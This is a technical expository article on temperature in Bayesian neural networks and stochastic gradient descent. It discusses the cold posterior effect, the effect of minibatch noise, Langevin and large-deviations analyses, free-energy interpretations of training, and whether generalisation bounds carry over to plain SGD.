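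Wenzel and colleagues found that T = 1 often doesn't give the best predictions. They sampled weights for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews, then averaged the sampled networks' predictions. At T = 1 these averages were worse than the predictions of a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent, but they improved significantly at temperatures well below 1. This is called the cold posterior effect. With 50,000 examples, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every example ten times (β = 500,000) and raising the prior to the tenth power, which narrows it.

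The effect implies that something is wrong with the likelihood, the prior or the sampling. Researchers have proposed explanations of all three kinds.

**Data augmentation** changes the likelihood. Image classifiers usually train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, but the usual formula still counts each image once. If the copies of an image count as three independent images, the appropriate value is β = 3n, which looks like T = 1/3 under the usual formula. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) sampled networks with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found little evidence of a cold posterior effect without augmentation. But Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (*Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect*, 2022) derived likelihoods that treat augmentation properly, and the effect persisted.

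The labels may also be more reliable than the likelihood assumes. In *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, Aitchison (2020) observes that image datasets often include only images whose labels are clear. Suppose three people label an image independently, and it enters the dataset only if they agree. The probability of the agreed label is then the product of three equal factors, so its log-likelihood should count three times. Tripling the log-likelihood again resembles setting T = 1/3.

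Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior over weights causes the effect. They found that a typical network drawn from this prior assigns most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. If only the likelihood is tempered, cooling gives the data more influence relative to the prior. If the whole posterior is tempered, cooling leaves that balance unchanged and concentrates the distribution around its most probable weights. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) tried priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. These priors reduced the effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in a convolutional one.

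**Inaccurate sampling** can make the actual temperature higher than the nominal one. For example, if SGLD runs with η = 0.001 and β = 50,000, and the minibatch gradient has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each weight, the minibatch noise has the same variance as the injected noise. A run with a nominal temperature of T = 1 then behaves roughly as if T were 2, and lowering the nominal temperature to 0.1 brings the actual one down to about 1.1. A cold posterior could therefore appear to perform better only because its actual temperature is closer to 1. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler with several diagnostics and concluded that its errors did not explain the cold posterior effect.

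Zambon and colleagues found that the choice of sampler can matter in large networks. For the million-weight network, adaptive SGLD produced weight vectors with a squared length about 30% greater than their own method did at the same nominal temperature, so at least one of the two methods was not sampling the intended distribution accurately.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested several of these explanations separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. Augmentation, artificial selection of clear labels, and a bad prior could each produce the effect alone, but a real dataset with carefully selected labels did not show it. They concluded that the effect probably has no single cause.

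*The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (Zhang, Wu and co-authors, 2024) proves a condition that covers several of these cases: cooling helps only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning that other distributions over weights would fit both the training data and new data better. This explains why cooling can help with different mistakes in the prior or the likelihood, but it doesn't identify which mistake affects a particular network.

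Recent work treats the best temperature as specific to each problem. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and co-authors (2025) note that colder is not always better and estimate a suitable temperature from the data. Researchers are also still studying the role of the prior (e.g. Cheng and colleagues, 2026). No explanation is generally accepted, and the evidence for several contributing causes is stronger than for any single one.

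By contrast, the best temperature range on the artificial task of Zambon and colleagues was T = 1 to 5, so the posterior there should be warm if anything. The task's dataset kept its ambiguous examples, about 10% of the total, unlike a dataset with carefully selected labels. The result is therefore consistent with Aitchison's explanation, but it concerns single weight vectors, not averaged predictions.

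### One sample or an average of many

Averaging predictions over samples can change the best temperature even if the model, data and sampler stay the same. Because the squared loss and the log loss are convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. The difference measures how much the samples disagree, and for the squared loss it is half the variance of the predictions.

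Disagreement between samples usually grows with temperature. When it does, the best temperature for an average of samples is at least as high as the best temperature for a single sample, because below the single-sample optimum the individual losses are higher and averaging reduces the loss by less.

The linear regression example makes this concrete. Let a = d/β and c = σ²d/n. For d much smaller than n, the population loss above σ²/2 is approximately

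average of many samples: (a² + c)/(2(1 + a)²),

single sample: the same plus a/(2(1 + a)).

The extra term is the variance of the individual samples, which averaging removes. At β = 3,000, averaging many samples reduces the excess loss from 0.0167 for a single sample to 0.0006, which eliminates almost all of the excess loss caused by the injected noise.

Setting the derivative of the first expression to zero gives a = c, or β = n/σ², which is 1,000,000 in the example. This β gives the Bayesian posterior at T = 1 for labels with noise variance σ². For a single sample, if c is below 1/2, the excess loss keeps falling as β rises, so the best temperature is zero.

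An average over K independent samples lies between these cases, because it divides the extra term by K. A temperature above zero is then best only if K exceeds 1/(2c), which is 5,000 here. With fewer samples, colder is always better even though the prior and likelihood are both correct, so averaging too few samples can produce a cold posterior effect on its own. In this example, choosing the ideal temperature brings a negligible gain because the data determine the weights so precisely.

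These calculations keep the prior fixed and temper only the likelihood. If we temper the whole posterior instead, as Wenzel and colleagues do, then in linear regression the mean of the weights doesn't depend on temperature, so the average prediction of infinitely many samples is the same at every T. Only the estimated uncertainty changes.

In classification, a small change to the weights often leaves the predicted class unchanged, so noise may barely reduce a single sample's accuracy. A higher temperature can then reduce memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, which may be why single samples did best at T ≥ 1 in the artificial task. In the preprint, Zambon and colleagues add that any single sample is equally good for prediction at intermediate temperatures, because the test error hardly varies between samples. That is a reason not to search for the best sample, but averaging several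 could still help, because two networks with the same error rate can make different mistakes. For instance, if three classifiers for a two-class problem are each wrong 11% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only 3.4% of the time. Samples from one posterior make more similar mistakes than this, and in the artificial task no method could get below an error of about 0.1, so averaging had little room to improve on 0.113.

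## Does ordinary stochastic gradient descent have a temperature?

Most people train networks without injecting noise, so the only randomness in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), apart from the initial weights, comes from the choice of minibatches. Researchers often assign this randomness a temperature proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The analogy with temperature is exact only under assumptions that neural networks violate. It fails most clearly when a network fits every training example, because the minibatch noise disappears.

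### Matching the variances

Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradient of one randomly chosen training example. Averaging over b independently drawn examples divides this covariance by b, and the update multiplies the gradient by η, so minibatch noise has covariance η²C/b per step. Injected noise has variance 2η/β per weight per step. If every weight has the same gradient variance v, the two kinds of noise are equally strong when

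β = 2b/(ηv), or 1/β = ηv/(2b).

With η = 0.01, b = 128 and v = 0.2, this gives β = 128,000, or about 2.6n for n = 50,000 examples. Doubling the step size has the same effect on the temperature as halving the batch size. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calls η/b alone the "effective temperature", but a temperature in units of loss also depends on the gradient variance v.

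Equal variances give SGD a Gibbs distribution only if the minibatch noise is also Gaussian, equally strong and uncorrelated in all directions, and independent of the weights, and the steps are small. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) therefore limits the η/b rule to special cases such as roughly isotropic noise.

In SGLD, the minibatch noise and the injected noise together give a total temperature of 1/β + ηv/(2b). The ratio of minibatch variance to injected variance is ηβv/(2b). This ratio is proportional to η, so the injected noise dominates when the step size is small. With β = 50,000 and b and v as before, the ratio is 0.39 for η = 0.01 and 0.0039 for η = 0.0001.

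Plain SGD has no injected noise, only the noise from sampling batches. The total variance of that noise over training time t is tηv/b, which vanishes as the step size η shrinks, so SGD becomes ordinary gradient descent. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) notes that the limit stays random only if η/b is held fixed while both go to zero. A real batch contains at least one example, so b can't go to zero, and the Langevin equation for SGD is an approximation at finite step size, not a true limit.

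### A different temperature in each direction

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens near a minimum when the noise differs between directions. They assume Gaussian noise with constant covariance, small steps, and a quadratic loss whose curvature matrix H is positive in every direction. The weights then settle to a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

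HΣ + ΣH = (η/b) C.

If H and C have the same principal directions, the variance along direction i is ηvᵢ/(2bkᵢ), where kᵢ is the curvature and vᵢ the gradient variance. A Gibbs distribution would have variance 1/(βkᵢ), so each direction has its own inverse temperature, βᵢ = 2b/(ηvᵢ). The loss floor is still simple:

E[L] − L₀ = η Tr(C)/(4b),

where Tr(C) is the sum of the gradient variances. It replaces the d/(2β) of injected noise.

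Mandt and his colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample from a Bayesian posterior with little computation. They found that the step size η = 2bd/(n Tr(C)) brings its long-run distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence. At this step size the temperature, averaged over directions, is exactly 1/n. In the example above it is about 0.026. Matching the posterior exactly requires replacing the step size with a matrix proportional to the inverse of C. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) likewise notes that a single learning rate can't match the noise to the curvature as required. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariances that Mandt and his colleagues predicted closely matched those of the actual weights. They also showed that momentum rescales the covariance without changing its shape. If each step keeps 90% of the previous velocity, the temperature is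 ten times higher.

In neural networks, the noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most. Half the squared error shows why. The gradient for example i is its error rᵢ times ∇fᵢ, the gradient of the network's output. Near a minimum, the curvature matrix is approximately the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, and C is the average of rᵢ²∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. If large errors aren't concentrated on examples with unusual output gradients, then

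C ≈ 2L × H.

The variance of the weights is then about ηL/b in every direction, whereas a Gibbs distribution is narrower along sharper directions. With L = 0.01, η = 0.01 and b = 128, a direction with curvature 10 has β = 128,000, and one with curvature 0.1 has β = 12.8 million.

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, started 50 SGD runs from the same trained weights of a small language model with 6.6 million weights, and tracked the variance between runs along the 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at roughly the same value in all 20 directions, and that value rose in proportion to the learning rate. Noise of equal strength in all directions would have made the variance inversely proportional to the curvature.

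### Noise that disappears when the network fits its data

Under the relation C ≈ 2L × H, the noise also depends on the weights, and it weakens as the loss falls. At a minimum that fits every example, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise is zero too.

For one weight with this noise and a fixed k in place of H, setting the probability flux to zero gives a long-run density proportional to

L^−(1 + b/(ηk)).

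Probability therefore falls as a power of the loss instead of exponentially. If the minimum loss is positive, this is an ordinary distribution around the minimum. If the minimum loss is zero, the density can't be normalised, because all the probability collapses onto the minimum.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found both cases in networks that only multiply weight matrices. Under simplifying assumptions about how the matrices line up, they reduced training to a separate equation for each feature of the target. When the labels were exact, the long-run distribution along each feature was a single point, the same one noiseless gradient descent reaches. The distribution was approximately Gibbs when the labels contained random errors, which no network can predict on fresh data.

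The loss floor changes too. Substituting C = 2LH into the formula for the floor gives

L = L₀ / (1 − η Tr(H)/(2b)).

For L₀ = 0, the floor is zero when η is below 2b/Tr(H). Above that threshold, the noise, which grows with distance from the minimum, pushes the weights away faster than the gradient pulls them back. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) calculates this threshold exactly for one model. The critical step size is proportional to the batch size while the batch is much smaller than the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly. For larger batches, it levels off at the limit for full-gradient descent. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a common practice that keeps η/b fixed, therefore stops working at large batches.

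Curvature also affects how easily SGD leaves a basin. In the one-weight model, the waiting time is of order (L_pass/L_min)^(b/(ηk)), where L_pass is the loss at the pass out of the basin. With b/η = 800 and a pass at twice the minimum loss, this expression is about 10²⁴ for k = 10 and 256 for k = 100. With injected noise, the exponential factor in the waiting time depends only on the barrier's height. SGD can therefore favour flat minima much more strongly than a Gibbs distribution does, though flatness does not reliably predict test error.

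### Finite steps and heavy tails

Ignashin and colleagues object to the Langevin picture for another reason. The usual Langevin approximation keeps the noise in plain SGD but drops the squared deterministic movement, even though the noise variance and the squared movement are both of order η² per step. Their alternative is to treat SGD as deterministic descent on a loss surface that changes with every minibatch.

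In their example with one weight, each minibatch has a random slope with mean zero and variance s₀, and a random curvature with mean k and variance Γ. The long-run variance of the weight is

ηs₀/(2k − ηΓ) in the Langevin approximation,

ηs₀/(2k − ηk² − ηΓ) in SGD.

If the curvature is the same in every minibatch, the second formula exceeds the first by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/2). This is the discretisation bias that Chok calculates for injected noise, and it is negligible when ηk is small. The Langevin approximation wrongly predicts a finite variance only when 2k − ηk² < ηΓ < 2k. For example, with k = 1, Γ = 3.2 and η = 0.5, the actual variance grows by about 5% per step. At η = 0.001, Γ would have to be almost 2,000 for the approximation to fail in this way.

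The correction still matters in practice, because full-gradient training often drifts towards weights where ηk is close to 2, a regime called the edge of stability. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) shows that minibatch noise lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable. In the language model, Ignashin and colleagues found that the Langevin formula underestimated the variance more as the learning rate rose, while their own formula, with one constant fitted at the lowest rate, remained accurate.

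The weight can have a long-run distribution even though its variance keeps growing. If the curvature in the example is Gaussian, a typical step multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 0.55, but an occasional minibatch with extreme curvature makes it several times larger. The weight then settles to a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. Gaussian gradients can therefore produce heavy-tailed weights if the noise grows with distance from the minimum.

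Researchers disagree about whether the gradient noise itself has heavy tails. Simsekli and colleagues (2019) reported that it does, which would rule out Brownian motion as a model even at small steps. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2021) argued that those measurements pooled many weights with very different noise levels, and that the noise in a single weight over many minibatches is close to Gaussian. The central limit theorem supports their argument for large batches, unless a few examples have enormous gradients.

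Ignashin and colleagues also conclude that SGD has no stationary distribution along nearly flat directions, because the variance there grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their large experiment covered only sharp directions, so the evidence for this spreading comes from a smaller model. Langevin diffusion also spreads without limit along a flat direction if there is no weight decay. SGD spreads slowly, because minibatch noise is weak where curvature is low. Corlouer and colleagues cite related work in which SGD gets stuck along such directions, unlike a Bayesian sampler.

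### Circulating weights

The Gibbs distribution has zero probability flux. Minibatch noise can instead keep probability moving in loops, even after the distribution has stopped changing.

A quadratic loss with two weights is enough to show this. Half the noise covariance per unit of time is D = ηC/(2b). The flux is zero only if HΣ = D, which requires H and C to have the same principal directions. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 3, and the noise is equally strong in both weights, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The long-run distribution is still Gaussian, but HΣ differs from D, and the average movement carries the weights around ellipses of constant density. Noise proportional to the curvature would cause no circulation near a quadratic minimum, so the circulation there measures how imperfectly the noise aligns with the curvature.

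Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) made this argument for deep networks in a paper whose title says that SGD "performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles". The long-run distribution has the form exp(−Φ/T), where T is proportional to the learning rate and the potential Φ depends on both the loss and the noise covariance. SGD then minimises a free energy in which Φ replaces the training loss. But any positive density can be written as exp(−Φ/T) for some Φ, so this form is informative only to the extent that we know Φ independently. Φ has an explicit formula only in special cases such as linear regression. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, also conclude that noise that varies with direction and position need not produce an equilibrium Gibbs distribution.

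### The long-run distribution without a Langevin equation

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, explain why setting β proportional to 1/η in the theory of SGLD does not give SGD's long-run distribution. The diffusion may need a time exponential in β, and therefore in 1/η, to converge. Discretisation errors accumulate over that time, so smaller steps make the bound worse.

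They analyse the discrete updates directly, using large-deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. Moving against the gradient requires an unlikely sequence of minibatches. SGD follows a given path with probability of about exp(−A/η), where A is larger for less likely paths. The paths between basins with the smallest A determine an energy E for each basin, and the long-run probability that SGD is in a basin is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η). The step size η therefore acts as the temperature, and the batch size affects the energies by changing the noise.

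For Gaussian noise of the same variance v/b everywhere, the energy is 2L/(v/b). The probability is proportional to exp(−2bL/(ηv)), which gives the same temperature as matching variances. For other noise, the most probable basin need not have the lowest loss. Suppose minimum A lies 0.03 below a pass and minimum B lies 0.02 below it, but the noise variance is 0.03 on A's side and 0.01 on B's. The energy rises by 2 × 0.03/0.03 = 2 from A to the pass, and by 2 × 0.02/0.01 = 4 from B. At η = 0.1, SGD is in B about exp(20), or 5 × 10⁸, times as often as in A, although A has the lower loss.

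Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD spends exponentially little time away from critical points, and that for every saddle point or maximum there is some minimum that it visits exponentially more often. In a simulation with two weights, the distribution of 1,000 runs resembled the prediction.

The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, which excludes most large networks. Each minibatch gradient is an average of gradients drawn from the n training examples, so at any given weights the noise covers at most n − 1 directions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, at least 950,001 directions have no noise. The theorem also describes infinitely long runs, but at small η, runs take exponentially long to cross between basins.

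### Measuring a temperature from loss and entropy

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, take the opposite approach. Instead of deriving a temperature from the noise, they measure the average training loss U and the entropy S of the weights at each learning rate and define the temperature as

T = dU/dS,

the change in loss per unit change in entropy. Their hypothesis is that SGD minimises U − TS at a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

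They trained convolutional networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 for 1.6 million steps, at 28 learning rates from 0.00001 to 1. The small network, with a width of 8 channels, couldn't fit all the training images, but the large one, with 64, could. Normalisation made each network's output depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and they rescaled this vector to length 1 after every step so that changes in its length could not alter the effective learning rate.

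Measuring entropy accurately in so many dimensions is impossible, so they used an estimate based on distances. They took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of training, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. If the total length is ℓ, the estimate is

S = d ln ℓ − (d − 1) ln 1000,

up to a constant that doesn't affect dU/dS. Doubling all the distances raises the estimate by d ln 2. The estimate is essentially a measure of how large the cloud of recent weights is, and weights from one stretch of one run can't reveal basins that the run didn't visit.

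In the small network, the loss and entropy levelled off at values that rose with the learning rate, and the temperature rose smoothly as the learning rate increased from 0.00018 to 0.01. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.0052. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout training. The researchers calculated dU/dS from these changes over time, and it fell towards zero. They found the same pattern with ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

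They attribute the difference to the gradients near a minimum. If a network can't fit every example, the individual gradients stay large there even though their average vanishes, so noise keeps the weights moving. The individual gradients also vanish when the network can fit every example. In a toy problem on a sphere, SGD converged with two examples, which a single point could fit, but kept fluctuating with three, which no point could fit. The threshold η = 2b/Tr(H) gives a similar explanation for the large network's switch from convergence to fluctuation.

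In theory, the average size of the individual gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient near a perfect fit, but in the large network it shrank only as the full gradient to the power 0.78. The exponent approached 1 on smaller training sets, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the network was not large enough for the full dataset.

### How strong is this test?

The researchers fit the temperature. For each learning rate, they choose T so that U − TS is lowest at that rate among the rates they tried, and they acknowledge that the result minimises free energy "by construction". The hypothesis could fail only if no such T existed or if T didn't rise with the learning rate. Such a T exists and rises with the learning rate whenever the loss is a convex function of entropy along the measured curve and entropy rises with the learning rate.

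Many distributions pass this test without minimising the free energy. Take a quadratic loss, and suppose the weights are uniformly distributed in a box whose sides grow with the learning rate. The mean excess loss is proportional to the square of the side length, and the entropy S is d times the logarithm of the side length, up to a constant. The mean excess loss is therefore proportional to exp(2S/d), which is convex in S, so a temperature can be fitted at every learning rate and rises with the learning rate. But only a Gaussian minimises the free energy of a quadratic loss.

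SGD with unequal noise passes too. In the model of Mandt and colleagues, both U and S follow from the covariance, and

dU/dS = η Tr(C)/(2bd).

This is the temperature from matching variances, averaged over directions. The test therefore gives a sensible average temperature, but it can't show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. The temperature's fall to zero in the large network is also weak evidence for thermodynamics, because if a distribution of weights shrinks evenly around a quadratic minimum with zero loss, dU/dS equals 2U/d, which goes to zero whenever the loss does.

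The experiments show that the loss level and the spread of the weights rise together with the learning rate, and that large networks stop fluctuating at low learning rates. A stricter test would measure the gradient noise separately and check whether it predicts the fitted temperature. The researchers varied only the learning rate, so they didn't test momentum, Adam, or whether doubling the batch size halves T.

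### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

In a follow-up, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) define the temperature from measured gradient noise. They again study networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, but they mostly let its length r change.

In such networks the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so every noisy step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay shortens it. The gradient also shrinks like 1/r. If v is the gradient variance per direction at r = 1 and c is the weight-decay coefficient, noise adds η²(d − 1)v/(br²) to r² per step and decay removes 2ηcr². The two balance when

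r⁴ = η(d − 1)v/(2bc).

Now call c the pressure, r²/2 the volume and ηv/(2br²) the temperature. The balance becomes

pressure × volume = ((d − 1)/2) × temperature,

which has the form of the ideal gas law. Stronger weight decay compresses the weights as pressure compresses a gas. If the noise is equally strong in all directions perpendicular to the weight vector, the direction of the weights follows a Gibbs distribution at this temperature.

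In real networks the noise varies with direction, and the energy is Chaudhari and Soatto's unknown potential, not the training loss. The researchers therefore couldn't test whether SGD minimises free energy. They tested two other predictions on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. The length of the weight vector followed the balance formula, except at high learning rates combined with strong weight decay. But the gradient variance changed with the settings, and at strong weight decay the temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose.

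The other prediction concerns entropy:

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln c) = (d − 1)/2.

After smoothing, the measurements agreed with this relation to within about 3%. In thermodynamics it is a Maxwell relation, a consequence of minimising free energy, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues treat the agreement as support for the analogy. But the relation can be derived for these networks without thermodynamics. If we multiply all the weights by a, the learning rate by a² and the weight decay by 1/a², every SGD step is the same as before but a times larger. The long-run distribution is therefore also a times larger, and its entropy rises by (d − 1) ln a. This gives the relation exactly, whatever form the noise takes. The test therefore confirms that the training runs and entropy estimates were consistent, but it doesn't show that SGD minimises a free energy.

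### Which bounds carry over

| Result for injected noise | Does it hold for plain SGD? |
|---|---|
| The distribution never moves away from its stationary distribution (Cover) | Yes, for constant steps and independent minibatches, but the stationary distribution is SGD's own |
| Loss floor near a quadratic minimum | Yes, with ηTr(C)/(4b) in place of d/(2β) |
| Stability bound β/(2n) (Xu and Raginsky) | No, it requires the Gibbs distribution |
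| Bounds along the training path (Pensia and colleagues, Mou and colleagues) | No, they require Gaussian noise in every direction |
| Bound at every moment of training (Harel and colleagues) | No, it requires a known stationary density relative to the reference |

The path bounds fail for plain SGD because a step from a given weight vector can lead to only finitely many places, one for each possible minibatch. Replacing a training example moves some of these places, so some updates are possible under one dataset but not the other, and the KL divergence between the two update distributions is infinite. Gaussian noise avoids this because it makes every update possible under both datasets.

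Bounds that compare the weights with a Gaussian reference have a related problem. The KL divergence between two Gaussians contains −½ ln det Σ, so it becomes infinite if the weights have no spread in some direction. Mandt and colleagues note that noise that misses some directions produces such a covariance in the long run. At finite times the random initial weights still provide some spread, but nothing replenishes it. Suppose weight decay shrinks the spread by a factor of e in the 950,001 directions without noise. Each direction then adds 0.57 to the divergence, about 540,000 in total, which gives a PAC-Bayes bound of 2.3 for 50,000 examples. Without weight decay, those directions could keep their initial spread, but the directions that fit the data still contract as the noise dies out. Shrinking the spread by a factor of e in 50,000 directions is enough to give a vacuous bound of 0.53.

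Mandt and colleagues suggest adding very small noise, equal in all directions, to keep the covariance invertible. This makes the divergence finite but turns SGD into SGLD at a very low temperature. With matched weight decay, the bound of Harel and colleagues then applies approximately, but it is vacuous unless the added noise brings β below about 0.72n.

Inserting the effective temperature into the formula despite these objections doesn't help either. The first example in this section had β ≈ 2.6n, which gives a bound of 0.94 for an initial loss of 0.69. A bound below 0.5 would require η/b to be about 3.6 times larger, and even this temperature would disappear as training went on if the network fit its data.

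### Does the effective temperature predict test error?

The evidence is indirect. The bound of Harel and colleagues is vacuous without injected noise, but their networks still generalised well on MNIST without it, so we can't tell how well SGD generalises from the injected temperature alone. The two studies led by Sadrtdinov test predictions about loss, entropy and the length of the weight vector, not about the generalisation gap.

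There is better evidence that η/b is a useful quantity. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments in which raising the batch size during training gave similar training and test curves to lowering the learning rate. Smith and Le (2018) found that at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. This best batch size was proportional to both the learning rate and the number of training examples, n. If the gradient variance stays similar, the best effective β is then proportional to n. This fits the idea that temperature matters relative to the size of the dataset, but it doesn't support the bounds as predictors, because they always improve with more noise and so can't identify a best batch size.

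Other experiments suggest that minibatch noise is often unnecessary. Corlouer and colleagues describe work by Geiping and co-authors, who matched SGD's performance using full gradients and an explicit penalty on large minibatch gradients. They also describe work by Vyas and co-authors (2024), who trained convolutional networks and transformers on new data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise ended at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. Because no example was repeated, there was no ordinary generalisation gap for the noise to reduce. The finding applies to training on very large datasets, and doesn't settle whether noise limits memorisation when a network trains on the same examples many times.
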